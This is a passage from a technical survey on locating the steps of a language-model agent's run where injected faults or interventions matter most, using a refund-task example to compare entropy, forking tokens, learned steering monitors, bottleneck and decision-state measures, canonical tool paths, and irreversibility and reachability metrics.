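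In the refund task, suppose the agent pays $40 at once in 97% of runs, splits the payment in 2% and pays $80 in 1%. The entropy of this choice is only 0.15, but forcing the agent to pay $80 would ruin the run. Now suppose that at step 3 the agent uses the customer record half the time and searches by date otherwise. The entropy is 0.69, but the two actions' chances of success differ by only 0.02.

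A model can learn from reward only where its behavior varies, so it makes sense that most of the learning happens at uncertain tokens. The training results don't establish that changing a single uncertain token would change the answer.

### What a language model's confidence measures

A policy's confidence is a good proxy for how much a mistake matters only if the policy has learned the consequences of mistakes. In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) considered an attacker who can watch a program play but can't use its network, and who can train an imitator to predict the program's actions. Inkawhich and colleagues argue that the imitator's confidence can't replace the score of Lin and colleagues, because the imitator has seen only one way of playing and never learned which actions lead to a loss. They instead predicted the state that would follow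 each possible action, estimated its value, and attacked when these values differed widely, which is close to using the value spread.

A language model also begins as an imitator, because it is first trained to predict text. It may be confident about a token because the token is correct, because grammar requires it, or because the phrase is common. Reinforcement learning can later bring its probabilities closer to what succeeds, but it may leave much of the original pattern in place. When Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way, about 87% of the positions with the highest entropy were the same before and after.

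### Which tokens change the answer

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, also look for forking tokens, but define them as tokens whose replacement greatly changes the distribution of final answers. At each position in an answer written by GPT-3.5, they replaced the token with other tokens that the model had given a probability of at least 5%, then had the model complete the answer 30 times for each replacement.

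One question required the model to identify an actress by her date of birth. At the first token, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, with a probability of only about 40%. After the model wrote "Mia" as the 34th token, it was almost certain to give the wrong answer, Mia Sara, whose probability was close to 100% at the last token. Some forks were much less obvious. In one arithmetic problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by".

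How often forks occurred depended on the task. Bigelow and colleagues found an abrupt change in the likely outcome in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, but in none of the answers to a simple coin-flip problem. These rates are rough because the study used only 30 questions per task and one model. The method also takes a lot of compute, about a million tokens for each answer analyzed.

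A fork in this sense requires only a little uncertainty, enough for the model to have a plausible alternative. If one token has a probability of 95% and another 5%, the entropy is about 0.20, well below the threshold that Wang and colleagues use, but the 5% token could still lead to a different answer.

### Paraphrases and confident mistakes

High entropy can also come from a choice between ways of saying the same thing. If the refund agent is equally likely to begin its email with "Hi", "Hello" or "Dear", the entropy of that token is 1.10. The token would count as a fork under Wang and colleagues' threshold, but the choice of greeting doesn't affect Maria's refund.

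The entropy of a whole step depends on how the entropies of its tokens are combined. Adding them makes long emails look critical because they are long. Averaging them can hide the one token that matters. If a payment call has 50 tokens, and the agent is certain of 49 but gives two amounts equal probability for the other, the average entropy is only about 0.014 nats. Taking the highest entropy in the step preserves the uncertainty about the amount, but it gives an even higher score to an email whose greeting could be worded in several ways.

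A tester could reduce this problem by sampling several versions of a step and grouping those that mean the same thing. Grouping is easy for a payment, where only the recipient and the amount matter, and harder for an email. The method also requires sampling the policy several times at every step.

Sampling doesn't help with confident mistakes. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that the shop refunds only half the price after 14 days and writes "$20" with a probability of 99%. The entropy is about 0.06 if there is only one alternative, so the step where the run goes wrong looks like one of the safest. The answer about Mia Sara is similar, since the model was nearly certain by the time it finished.

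The most important limitation of entropy for placing faults is that it measures how uncertain the agent is after reading one particular reply. Suppose the agent is almost certain to write "$40" when the order record gives the right price, and "$20" when a fault changes the price to $20. The entropy is close to zero in both cases, even though the fault has moved nearly all the probability from one action to the other. The loss bound depends on both this shift and the value spread. The tester can measure the shift only by comparing the agent's probabilities with and without the fault.

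### Steering an agent at every step

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, tested whether uncertainty can locate the steps where an intervention changes the result. Their interventions, which they call steering, were meant to help the agent. For every step of a run except the last, they replayed the run up to that point, inserted a message, and let the agent continue to the end. The effect of steering at that step is the new score minus the original.

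They tried four kinds of message at each step:

- a reflection by the agent's own model on its progress towards the goal
- a critique from a checker that can inspect a copy of the environment
- the next action, chosen by a stronger model
- advice from the agent's own model based on a list of mistakes the agent had made on other tasks

This produced about 82,000 continuations of 1,864 runs. The runs came from two agents, built on Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, and three benchmarks. In AppWorld the agent writes code to operate simulated apps, in ALFWorld it does household tasks described in text, and in WebShop it buys products from a simulated store.

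Li and colleagues computed 14 uncertainty scores at every step from the model's token probabilities, leaving out methods that need several samples per step. The scores included several versions of entropy and token probability, as well as P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own step is correct.

On AppWorld, uncertainty was a moderately good predictor of which runs would fail. A classifier using all 14 scores reached an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. AUROC is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

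The scores were much worse at finding the right step within a failed run. For the advice based on past mistakes, Li and colleagues compared each score's ranking of the steps with the ranking by measured gain. P(True) had the highest median rank correlation, at only 0.15 for both agents, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. For every score, the correlation was negative in at least a quarter of the runs.

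Scores that were good at detecting failure weren't generally good at locating the steps where steering helped. For Qwen, the scores' rankings on these two tasks had a correlation of −0.41. P(True) was among the weakest at detecting failure, with an AUROC of 0.44 for Qwen, but it most consistently identified where steering helped. For both agents and all four kinds of message, its top-ranked step was the best one more often than a randomly chosen step was.

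Some of the weak correlation may come from noise. Each effect appears to rest on a single continuation, and an AppWorld task either succeeds or fails, so a lucky rerun can make an unimportant step look decisive. Rerunning from a step without any message also changed results, although both agents ran at temperature 0, which should make a model choose its most likely token every time. So even a perfect measure of importance would not have reached a correlation of 1. But noise can't explain why the scores that detected failure best were not the best at locating steps.

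The best step also depended on the kind of message. Within a failed run, the step rankings for the four kinds were almost independent, with average correlations between 0.02 and 0.19. The kinds were somewhat more consistent in which runs they could rescue, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.66. Faults may behave similarly, so the best step for a timeout could be a poor one for a false price.

### Learning where to intervene

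Li and colleagues then trained a monitor, called VoS, to predict the gain from steering at each step. VoS uses all 14 scores and the step's position in the run, and steers with the advice based on past mistakes. Because steering can spoil a run that was going well, VoS acts only when the predicted gain exceeds a threshold, which they set to limit how many successful runs it disturbs. On AppWorld, steering at a random step lowered the average score of successful runs by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1.

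VoS improved the results in all 12 settings, which covered both agents, all three benchmarks, and choosing the step either during the run or after it had finished. The average gain was 7.8 percentage points, and VoS beat the best of five existing uncertainty-based methods in 11 of the 12 settings. When the step was chosen afterwards, the gains ranged from 1 point for Qwen on AppWorld to almost 26 points for Qwen on ALFWorld. The uncertainty scores therefore contain useful information, but the monitor had to learn from thousands of measured interventions how to combine them.

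Part of the gain came from giving the agent another try. For Gemma on ALFWorld, VoS raised the success rate by 10.7 points when it chose the step afterwards, which was only 5.0 points more than rerunning from the same steps without a message. Measuring a fault's effect by replay requires the same comparison, because a rerun may fail for reasons unrelated to the fault.

Li and colleagues also trained the monitor on other targets, using AppWorld runs by Gemma. Without steering, the agent completed 69.0% of the tasks. When the monitor chose a step after the run, a monitor trained on the measured gains raised this to 73.4%, one trained on a judge's labels of which steps were correct raised it to 71.6%, and one trained to predict failure raised it to only 69.3%.

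The labels did less well partly because the first step the judge marked as wrong usually came in the last third of a run that could be rescued, whereas steering helped most in the middle. Steering even helped less at steps judged wrong than at steps judged correct.

These results come from two open models of moderate size, and the monitor needs token probabilities that many commercial models don't provide. Asking the agent to rate its own confidence was a poor substitute, because Gemma reported complete confidence at 86% of its steps. The interventions were also meant to rescue failing runs, whereas a tester usually injects a fault into a task the agent can do. The steps they identify may therefore not be the ones where a false reply would ruin a successful run. A tester could find those steps with the same procedure by replaying successful runs and inserting a fault at each suitable step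 instead of a helpful message.

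## Bottlenecks and branch points

Value spread and entropy describe the choice within a single state. Bottleneck methods instead use a map of which states can lead to which, and look for states that are hard to avoid, such as a doorway between two rooms. These states make useful subgoals because a program that has learned to reach the doorway can reuse that skill whenever its goal is on the other side.

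Bottlenecks also matter to testers because every successful run has to pass through a true bottleneck. A fault placed there, such as one on the order lookup in the refund task, will fire in every run that would otherwise have succeeded.

### How to find a bottleneck

McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, look for states that a program visits on successful runs but not on failed ones. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field, write the score as

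DD(s) = Π P(s in run) over successful runs × Π (1 − P(s in run)) over failed runs

Here P(s in run) is the number of visits to s divided by the length of the run. Because the score is a product, it is zero if even one successful run avoids s.

This score tends to be highest just after the decisive step. Suppose ten runs of the refund agent, each eight steps long, all read the returns policy correctly. Five then write "$40" and succeed, and five write "$80" and fail. All ten runs visit the state in which the agent is about to write the sum, so the failures lower its score. Only the successful runs visit the state in which the agent has written "$40", so its score is almost twice as high. The later states of the successful runs all have the same score as this one. A tester would have to look just before the earliest of these states to find the decisive choice.

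The Q-Cut algorithm of Menache and colleagues (2002) doesn't need failed runs. It treats the task as a network of pipes, where each possible move is a pipe and likelier moves have more capacity. It then finds the minimum cut, which is the set of pipes with the least total capacity whose removal would cut off the start from the goal. The bottlenecks are the states on the far side of those pipes. Q-Cut needs a map of the whole task. *Identifying Useful Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning by Local Graph Partitioning* (Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto, 2004) avoids this by dividing only a small map built from the program's most recent experience.

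Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, use a measure of how often a state lies on the shortest paths between other states:

b(v) = Σ w(s,t) × σ(s,t|v) / σ(s,t), summed over pairs of states s and t other than v

The weighted betweenness of a state v is the sum of w(s,t)·σ(s,t|v)/σ(s,t) over all pairs of other states s and t, where σ(s,t) is the number of shortest paths from s to t, σ(s,t|v) is the number of those that pass through v, and w(s,t) is the weight given to the pair. If every weight is 1, this is the standard betweenness of graph theory. Şimşek and Barto set the weight to the expected reward for going from s to t, so paths that yield no reward don't count.

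### Two rooms and a door

A small example shows how well betweenness matches the value of a choice. One room has two states, A1 and A2, another has B1 and B2, and the door between the rooms is a fifth state. An agent can move directly between the two states in each room, and between the door and any other state. Every path between the rooms goes through the door, so it lies on all four shortest paths between them (A1–B1, A1–B2, A2–B1 and A2–B2). No other state lies on a shortest path between two others.

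With the goal now at B1, the agent earns a reward of 1 for entering it, and each step of delay multiplies that reward by 0.95. At the door, stepping straight to B1 is worth 1. Stepping back into the first room, returning to the door and then entering B1 takes two extra steps and is worth 0.95² = 0.9025, so the wrong turn reduces the reward by 0.0975.

If the door instead locks behind an agent that steps back into the first room, the same wrong turn makes the agent lose the whole reward.

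| State | Shortest paths through it | Value spread if the agent can return | Value spread if the door locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 4 | 0.0975 | 1 |
| A1 or A2 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The example supports Karino and colleagues' objection that a bottleneck need not be critical. The lock makes the loss from a wrong turn about ten times as large, but the door still lies on the same four shortest paths between the rooms. Larger rooms make the mismatch worse. If each room had ten states, all connected to one another and to the door, the door would lie on 100 shortest paths, and the loss from a wrong turn that the agent could reverse would still be 0.0975.

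Even that loss comes only from the delay. Many tests of language-model agents count whether the task succeeded and ignore how long it took, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 1. A wrong turn then doesn't lower the score, as long as the agent recovers before it runs out of steps and isn't confused by the detour in its transcript.

A state can also be critical without being a bottleneck, because an agent that has strayed from the usual route can be in more danger than one that follows it. Suppose B2 has a trapdoor that the agent can't escape. A wrong move there makes the goal unreachable, but B2's betweenness with Şimşek and Barto's weights is still zero because no shortest path to the goal goes through it.

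On this map, the minimum cut identifies the bottleneck less clearly than betweenness does. Separating A1 from B1 requires removing two links, and four different pairs would work, one of which just isolates the starting state. If each room had three states and only one of them connected to the door, the minimum cut would be a single link beside the door.

Bottlenecks can still help a tester measure the harm a fault does. Klissarov and colleagues point out that differences between action values tend to vanish in long tasks, and that dividing a task at its bottlenecks makes them larger again. If the goal were 40 steps further on, the two-step detour would lower the action's value by only about 0.0125. If value were instead based on the time taken to reach a subgoal just past the door, the detour would again lower it by 0.0975. A tester of the refund agent could similarly check whether the agent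 has identified Maria's order. That result is less noisy than the outcome of the whole run because it doesn't depend on the five steps that follow.

### Decision states

At a branch point, the right action depends on what the agent is trying to achieve. Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, call such points decision states and find them with a program that learns to pursue many different goals. They compare its policy for a particular goal g with a default policy, which averages over the goals:

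D(s,g) = Σ π(a|s,g) ln [π(a|s,g) / π₀(a|s)], summed over actions, where π₀(a|s) = Σ p(g) π(a|s,g), summed over goals

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when knowing the goal makes no difference to the action. During training, Goyal and colleagues subtract a multiple of it from the reward. The program therefore learns to act the same way whatever the goal, except where using the goal earns enough reward to offset the penalty.

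Their example is a T-shaped maze in which the agent starts at the bottom of the stem and the goal is at the end of either arm. Along the stem the agent goes straight whatever the goal, so the divergence is zero. At the junction it goes left for one goal and right for the other. If both goals are equally likely, the default policy gives each turn a probability of one half, and the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69.

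Goyal and colleagues argue that every state in this maze is a bottleneck, so the notion is useless there, and that only the junction is a decision state. The criticism holds for a yes-or-no definition of a bottleneck but is overstated for betweenness, which is a matter of degree. If the stem and both arms have three states each, the junction lies on the shortest path between 27 pairs of states, and each of its neighbors on the path between only 14. But betweenness fails when the stem is long. With 20 states in the stem and one in each arm, the 11th state of the stem lies between 120 pairs and the junction between only 41, although an agent halfway along the stem has nothing to decide.

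After training on mazes with two rooms, the program with the penalty solved nearly all mazes with ten small rooms, while a standard program solved fewer than half. Goyal and colleagues also rewarded new programs for visiting decision states, and report that this improved exploration more than several established methods did. This is evidence that decision states are good places to explore from, but it doesn't show that a mistake there does serious harm.

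In the two-room example, suppose the goal is equally likely to be B1 or B2. The door is a decision state with a divergence of 0.69, the same as at the maze junction. But an agent that enters B2 by mistake needs only one more step to reach B1, so the loss from the mistake is 0.05. Karino and colleagues also object that methods that compare the best action across tasks give results that depend on which tasks the researcher includes. If the tasks have few best actions in common, almost every state looks like a branch point, and with a single task there is nothing to compare.

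A support agent's goals come from its tickets. Suppose nine in ten customers want a refund, one in ten wants a replacement lamp, and the agent always does what the customer asks. At the step where it acts on the request, the divergence is 0.11 for a refund and 2.30 for a replacement, which requires the agent to depart from its routine. If a truncated reply hid the request for a replacement, the agent might well issue the usual refund, so this would be a promising place for a fault.

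*Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) uses a stricter definition. It tests a program that generates pictures of what its actions would lead to before it carries them out, on games including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The study calls a state critical if at least one alternative action would make the puzzle unsolvable. By this definition, the door in the two-room example is critical only when it locks. After reinforcement learning, a larger share of the alternatives that the program examined came at critical states, although it was rewarded only for solving the puzzle. The average number of alternatives per plan rose only from 1.70 to 1.95, so training mainly changed which states the program examined alternatives at. Applying the definition requires knowing which actions make success permanently impossible, which is much easier to establish in Sokoban than in a shop's payment system.

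### Why transcripts never rejoin

All these methods need states that different runs can share. If a language-model agent's state is its whole transcript, the map of the task is a tree, because each transcript extends exactly one shorter transcript. Once two runs differ by a single word, they never reach the same state again. One run may find Maria's order through her customer record and another by date, but their transcripts stay different even when both contain the same order number. All successful runs share only the part before they first diverge, which may be no more than Maria's ticket. An early transcript may have high betweenness simply because many runs begin with it.

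To find bottlenecks, a tester has to group transcripts that are alike in the ways that matter. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) sets three requirements for simplifying a task by this kind of grouping: the simplified version should still allow near-optimal behavior, be efficient to construct, and make learning or planning faster. The two obvious ways to group the refund agent's transcripts both have trouble meeting the first requirement.

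One option is to group transcripts by the state of the world, such as the contents of the shop's database. But the agent doesn't change the database until it issues the refund at step 6, so all the earlier steps would fall into one group. That group would include the steps before and after the agent finds the order, although it should act differently at each. Identifying the order is a bottleneck that this grouping misses, because it changes what the agent knows without changing the database.

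Grouping by tool call separates these moments, because a run that has looked up the order differs from one that hasn't. But if the tester compares only tool names, a run that refunded $40 falls into the same group as one that refunded $80. Including the arguments of the calls separates these two runs, though it also makes the groups smaller and they recur less often, so the tester needs more runs to tell which groups successful runs share.

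### Canonical solution paths

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, grouped runs by the names of the tools they used. The runs came from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in which agents use applications such as Gmail, Notion and BigQuery. A typical task takes about 20 rounds of tool calls. Each of 22 language models attempted each task three times, producing 7,003 recorded runs.

Lee calls a tool canonical for a task if more than half of the successful runs used it, regardless of the order of the calls or their arguments. A run's adherence to this canonical path is the number of tools that appear in both the run and the canonical set, divided by the number that appear in either. If the refund task had six canonical tools, and a run used five of them plus one other, its adherence would be 5/7, or about 0.71. Lee compared each run only with successful runs by models from other families,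 so that a model's own runs didn't affect the canonical set used to score it.

The successful runs were often alike. On 58% of the tasks with enough successful runs to compare, pairs of these runs had an average overlap of more than 0.6 by the same measure.

The main comparison used pairs of model and task in which the model had both succeeded and failed. There were 515 of these, or 22.5% of all pairs, and 488 had enough data to analyze. Average adherence was 0.060 higher in the successful runs (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077). Lee estimates that a difference of this size is associated with a 5.3 percentage point increase in the chance of success. The difference shrank to 0.036 when Lee excluded tools whose names revealed the subject of the task.

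The gap appeared late in the run. It was close to zero after a tenth of the run, about 0.012 at the halfway point and 0.015 after three-quarters, and only the last of these three was statistically significant. By the end it was 0.039 in this part of the analysis, which used slightly fewer cases. After one call outside the canonical set, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too.

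Lee concludes from this that agents drift gradually from the canonical path and that this drift causes them to fail. If Lee is right, a search for a single decisive step is less likely to find one.

### Does leaving the path cause failure?

Each comparison uses the same model and task, so neither a weaker model nor a harder task can explain the difference. The main remaining explanation is randomness in sampling the model's output.

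But chance can also affect success in ways other than through the choice of tools. For example, the refund agent might misread the price, fail to make sense of the total and start trying unusual tools. The misreading would then cause both the low adherence and the failure. Lee acknowledges that the study can't exclude an unobserved factor of this kind, and proposes copying a run three-quarters of the way through, steering one copy back towards the canonical tools, and leaving the other alone. Until someone runs this experiment, we know only that leaving the path is associated with failure, not that it causes failure.

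Part of the association may be built into the measure. Many tasks end with a step that is required for success, such as writing a file. The tool for that step will usually be canonical, so a run that stops early has lower adherence because it failed. In Lee's example, an agent had to create a milestone on GitHub, and the canonical tools were for fetching data, writing a file and declaring the task done. The failed run ended without writing the file.

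The same illustration does not fit well with gradual drift. The failed run made the same choices as the successful one for five steps. At the sixth it fetched a web page, then made 32 more calls outside the canonical set without recovering. The choice at step 6 may well have decided the result, but confirming this would require a rerun from that point.

The lack of an early gap also doesn't show that early mistakes are harmless, because adherence doesn't measure the content of the calls. A refund agent that writes "$80" at step 5 can still call every canonical tool in the right order. Its adherence would be 1, but Maria would get the wrong sum. The clustering of unusual calls is also weak evidence for drift, because calls can cluster without one making the next more likely. For example, an agent that needs to read three web pages will call the same tool three times in a row.

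Lee also estimates that if a monitor restarted the third of runs with the lowest adherence once they were three-quarters complete, their success rate would rise from 44.9% to 53.7%, a gain of 8.8 points. The statistical model behind this estimate assumes that the restarted runs would follow the canonical path as closely as successful runs do. Across the 515 mixed cases, 49.4% of all runs succeeded, so if the restarted runs were typical of these cases, simply trying again without special guidance would provide about half of the gain.

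### Canonical tools as places for a fault

The canonical set is useful for placing faults even if the causal claim is wrong, because it shows which tools a successful run is likely to call and therefore where a fault is likely to fire. Lee doesn't claim that each canonical tool is necessary, and a tool used in only 51% of successful runs isn't. A tester looking for bottlenecks would raise the threshold to nearly 100%.

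When a task has several equally good solutions, the canonical set contains only what they share. Lee regards this as a difficulty, but it helps a tester who is looking for bottlenecks. For example, if some successful refund runs search for the customer and others search by date, a high threshold removes both searches and keeps the order lookup, which is the bottleneck.

The tester still has to find out how much depends on each of these tools and which kind of fault would matter there. In the Toolathlon runs, agents responded to about 47% of errors by calling the same tool again, in both successful and failed runs, so even at a bottleneck a single timeout may often add just one extra call.

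## Irreversibility as a measure

In the two-room example, locking the door turned a short delay into the loss of the whole reward, but no bottleneck score changed. Measures of irreversibility can detect this difference because they estimate whether an agent can get back to where it was before it acted.

### Learning to go back

The most direct way to find out whether an agent can undo an action is to have it try. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained two policies for simulated robots. A forward policy learned the task, and a reset policy learned to return the robot to its starting state, so that a person didn't have to put everything back after each attempt. If the reset policy earns 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise, its action value Q_reset(s,a) is the probability that it gets back after action a. The forward policy may take an action only if

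Q_reset(s,a) > Q_min

Otherwise the reset policy takes over. In a small grid with squares the agent couldn't leave, raising the threshold Q_min from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78%, and the agent solved the task just as quickly. For a robot learning to run on a cliff, the method needed roughly a tenth as many manual resets as standard training and earned a higher reward.

A reset policy may fail to get back from a reversible state because it lacks the skill. Eysenbach and colleagues treat a state as irreversible after N failed attempts, but acknowledge that these failures don't prove it is. When a robot arm learned to push a puck, allowing four attempts instead of one cut manual resets by a further factor of 2.5. Some states that looked irreversible after one attempt may have been recoverable, but resets could also have fallen because a stuck robot waits longer for each one when it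 has to try four times first.

For the refund task, a tester could have a second agent try to restore the shop's records after each step. The second agent could easily reopen a closed ticket, but to recover a payment it would have to ask Maria to return the money. If she does so 30% of the time, Q_reset for the payment is 0.30, whether the first agent paid $40 or $80.

### How much an action rules out

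Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted agents to avoid needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x;y) = max E[γ^N], taken over all policies

N is the number of steps the agent needs to reach y, and γ is a discount factor. With γ = 1, the reachability R is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y. With a smaller γ, a slower return lowers R. If getting back takes ten steps and γ is 0.99, R is about 0.90.

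The simplest measure, unreachability, is 1 − R(s;s′), where s is the state after the action and s′ is a baseline state to compare it with. It takes its maximum value of 1 after any irreversible action, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability instead measures how many states the agent has put out of reach:

d(s;s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′;x) − R(s;x), 0), summed over all states x, where |S| is the number of states

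Suppose the refund agent can pay Maria any multiple of $20 up to a total of $80 and can't take money back. The five states are $0, $20, $40, $60 and $80 paid. With nothing paid as the baseline and γ = 1, the measures are as follows.

| Payment | Unreachability | States out of reach | Relative reachability | Can the total still be $40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | Yes |
| $40 | 1 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | Yes |
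| $80 | 1 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | No |

Krakovna and colleagues tested the measures as penalties in small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to move a box out of its way, and the shortest path pushes the box permanently into a corner. Agents with the relative reachability penalty took the longer, safer path, while agents with the unreachability penalty pushed the box into the corner. The exact calculation compares every pair of states, so it is practical only in worlds about this size. A tester could instead use a short list of outcomes that matter, as in the table.

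The choice of baseline matters when people as well as the agent change the environment. If the baseline is the state at the start of the run, a parcel that a courier delivers during the run is counted as an effect of the agent. In one test with this baseline, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step. They also compare how the two outcomes develop later, because the measure would otherwise miss delayed effects, such as a refund that the payment service sends overnight.

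### Irreversible actions that do no harm

The correct payment of $40 has a higher relative reachability score than the mistaken payment of $20, because it rules out more states. Reaching a goal is often irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs, and they let the reward for the task outweigh the penalty.

Eysenbach and colleagues' rule makes no such allowance. In one of their grids, the agent could finish at either of two goals that were equally good for the task. It couldn't leave one of them, and the reset policy kept it away from that goal. Their method assumes that at least one successful ending is reversible. The refund task breaks this assumption, and with Q_min at 0.4 the agent would never pay a refund.

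A tester cares mainly about whether an action rules out success. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others. If "$40 paid" gets all the weight, the score is the drop in the best achievable chance of a correct refund, and the payments of $20, $40 and $80 score 0, 0 and 1. This measure is close to a difference in action values, but it assumes that the agent acts optimally afterwards. The $20 payment scores 0 because the agent could still send the rest, but an agent that never notices the shortfall fails anyway.

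Reversible actions can also do harm. Suppose the agent has a limit of ten steps for the eight-step refund. If it opens the wrong order and needs three extra steps to recover, it runs out of steps before it can close the ticket, even though it did nothing permanent. A tester can allow for this by counting an action as reversible only if the agent can undo it and still have enough steps to finish.

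Puzzles also differ in reversibility. *PACE* (2026) contrasts Sokoban, where a box in a corner is stuck for good, with sliding puzzles, where the player can reverse every mistake. With unlimited moves, a wrong slide only delays the solution.

### Precedence

Precedence needs only recorded runs, whereas a reset policy has to practice going back and reachability requires a map of the states. *There Is No Turning Back*, by Grinsztajn and colleagues, starts from the observation that if two events always happen in the same order, something irreversible probably separates them. The precedence ψ(s,s′) is the probability that s′ comes after s, given that both occur in the same run.

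Suppose a tester draws 100 pairs of moments from recorded runs, each pair consisting of one visit to s and one to s′. If s′ comes later in 97 of them, ψ(s,s′) is about 0.97, and the opposite order has a share of 0.03. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that when an action leads from s to s′, this opposite share is at least half the probability that the agent later returns to s:

ψ(s′,s) ≥ φ(s,a) / 2

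Here φ(s,a) is the probability that the agent returns to s under its current policy, assuming the action always leads to s′. The factor of one half makes sense because an agent that keeps going back and forth produces the two orders about equally often. With a share of 0.03, the agent returns at most 6% of the time, which suggests an irreversible change. But if that share is estimated from 100 independent pairs, the true value could plausibly be as high as 0.085, in which case the agent could return up to 17% of the time.

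If s′ comes later in only 50 of the 100 pairs, the bound is 100%, which rules nothing out. An even split gives no sign of an irreversible change, but it doesn't prove that the agent can easily go back. Suppose half of the runs start with a ticket open and half with it closed, and in either state the agent has only a 5% chance of ever changing it. The pairs split evenly by symmetry, but after closing a ticket, the agent reopens it only 5% of the time.

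In large tasks the same state seldom recurs, so Grinsztajn and colleagues train a neural network to predict which of two observations came first, using pairs that are at most a fixed number of steps apart. They treat a change as irreversible when the network's confidence in the order exceeds a threshold, and they either penalize or block such changes.

### Changes that nobody bothers to undo

Precedence depends on what the agent does, so a step that the agent could undo but never does looks irreversible. The refund agent closes Maria's ticket at the end of every run and never reopens it. "Closed" comes after "open" in all 100 pairs, so closing the ticket looks as permanent as sending the money, although one click would reopen it.

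Grinsztajn and colleagues warn about this false positive. They reduce the risk by using agents that are still learning, whose behavior changes over time, and by encouraging some randomness in the agents' actions. A finished agent that follows the same routine on every ticket has neither source of variety.

They also prove a result about whether any policy could undo a change, assuming the agent takes every action with a probability above ρ in every state. If some sequence of K actions is certain to undo the change, the opposite order must make up at least ρ^K / 2 of the pairs. For ρ = 0.05 and K = 3, that is about 1 pair in 16,000, so a tester needs far more than 100 pairs to rule out a three-step undo. The result is almost useless for a language-model agent, because the probability of any particular email or tool call can be extremely small.

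A tester who controls the environment can detect the false positive by telling an agent to undo the change and seeing whether it succeeds. This amounts to using a reset policy. Precedence is still useful for choosing which changes to try.

### Searching for the point of no return

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) avoids testing every state of a long run this way by calling a state reversible if the agent can still get back to the start. Once this becomes impossible, it stays impossible, so every run has a reversible part followed by an irreversible part, which may be empty. A binary search finds the boundary by testing the middle state, then the middle of whichever half contains the boundary, and so on. A run of 200 steps needs about eight tests. In a maze task, the method needed about 3,260 answers from a supervisor to label 200,000 states.

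They used the labels to train a classifier that recognizes when a robot is stuck. In the maze, it correctly marked the path to the goal as reversible, but it marked all other areas as irreversible, including some that the agent could leave. This helped the agent by keeping it on the path to the goal. A tester using the same classifier would get false alarms wherever the agent strayed from its usual route.

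Like Eysenbach and colleagues, Xie and colleagues assume that a successful agent stays in reversible states. In the refund task, the search would find the payment at step 6 in both good and bad runs, so it identifies only the step after which the sum can no longer be corrected.

### Rolling back a bad step

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, built on precedence but replaced the neural network with a direct count. For every action, their method keeps a running estimate Φ(s,a) of how often the program gets back to s within K steps. It uses this estimate to reduce the reward for actions that seem hard to reverse:

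r′ = r − λ(1 − Φ(s,a)), where λ sets the size of the penalty

The method also has a rollback, in which the environment returns the program to the previous state if an action turns out much worse than the program predicted.

The method was tested on two simple tasks. In Cliff Walking, the program loses 100 points and returns to the start if it falls. In Taxi, it loses 10 points for picking up or dropping off a passenger illegally. The full method cut falls from 2.2 per game to 0.004, and illegal moves from 110 to 0.07. The parts of the method were also tested separately.

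| Average reward per game | Cliff Walking | Taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning | −399.8 | −1,652.9 |
| Reversibility penalty only | −427.5 | −1,686.1 |
| Rollback only | −174.9 | −551.8 |
| Full method | −179.8 | −567.1 |

The rollback accounts for all of the improvement, and the reversibility penalty made the results slightly worse. Sorstkins and colleagues attribute this to harmless loops and resets, which distort the reversibility estimate. The penalty also applies to good moves, because an efficient route never returns to an earlier square. An illegal drop-off loses 10 points even though it is reversible, since it leaves the taxi where it was.

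The rollback's success is also weak evidence of learning. In Taxi, the program with only the rollback used it 110 times per game, almost exactly as often as the standard program made illegal moves. Its reward was 1,101 points higher, about the 1,100 points that canceling 110 penalties of 10 points would save. The program apparently kept trying illegal moves, and the environment kept undoing them. Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a way to restore the previous state, which a shop doesn't have once it has paid a customer.

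### The same mistake with and without a way back

Irreversible steps may also be difficult for other reasons, so a high failure rate there doesn't show that irreversibility is the cause. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, tried to separate irreversibility from other sources of difficulty in simulated robot tasks. Each task has a setting ρ, unrelated to the probability ρ above, that runs from 0, where the robot can recover from almost anything, to 1, where the irreversible region is largest. To label a state, a program saves the simulation, searches for a way back to the start, and restores the saved state. Because the search can miss a way back, some states may seem harder to reverse than they are.

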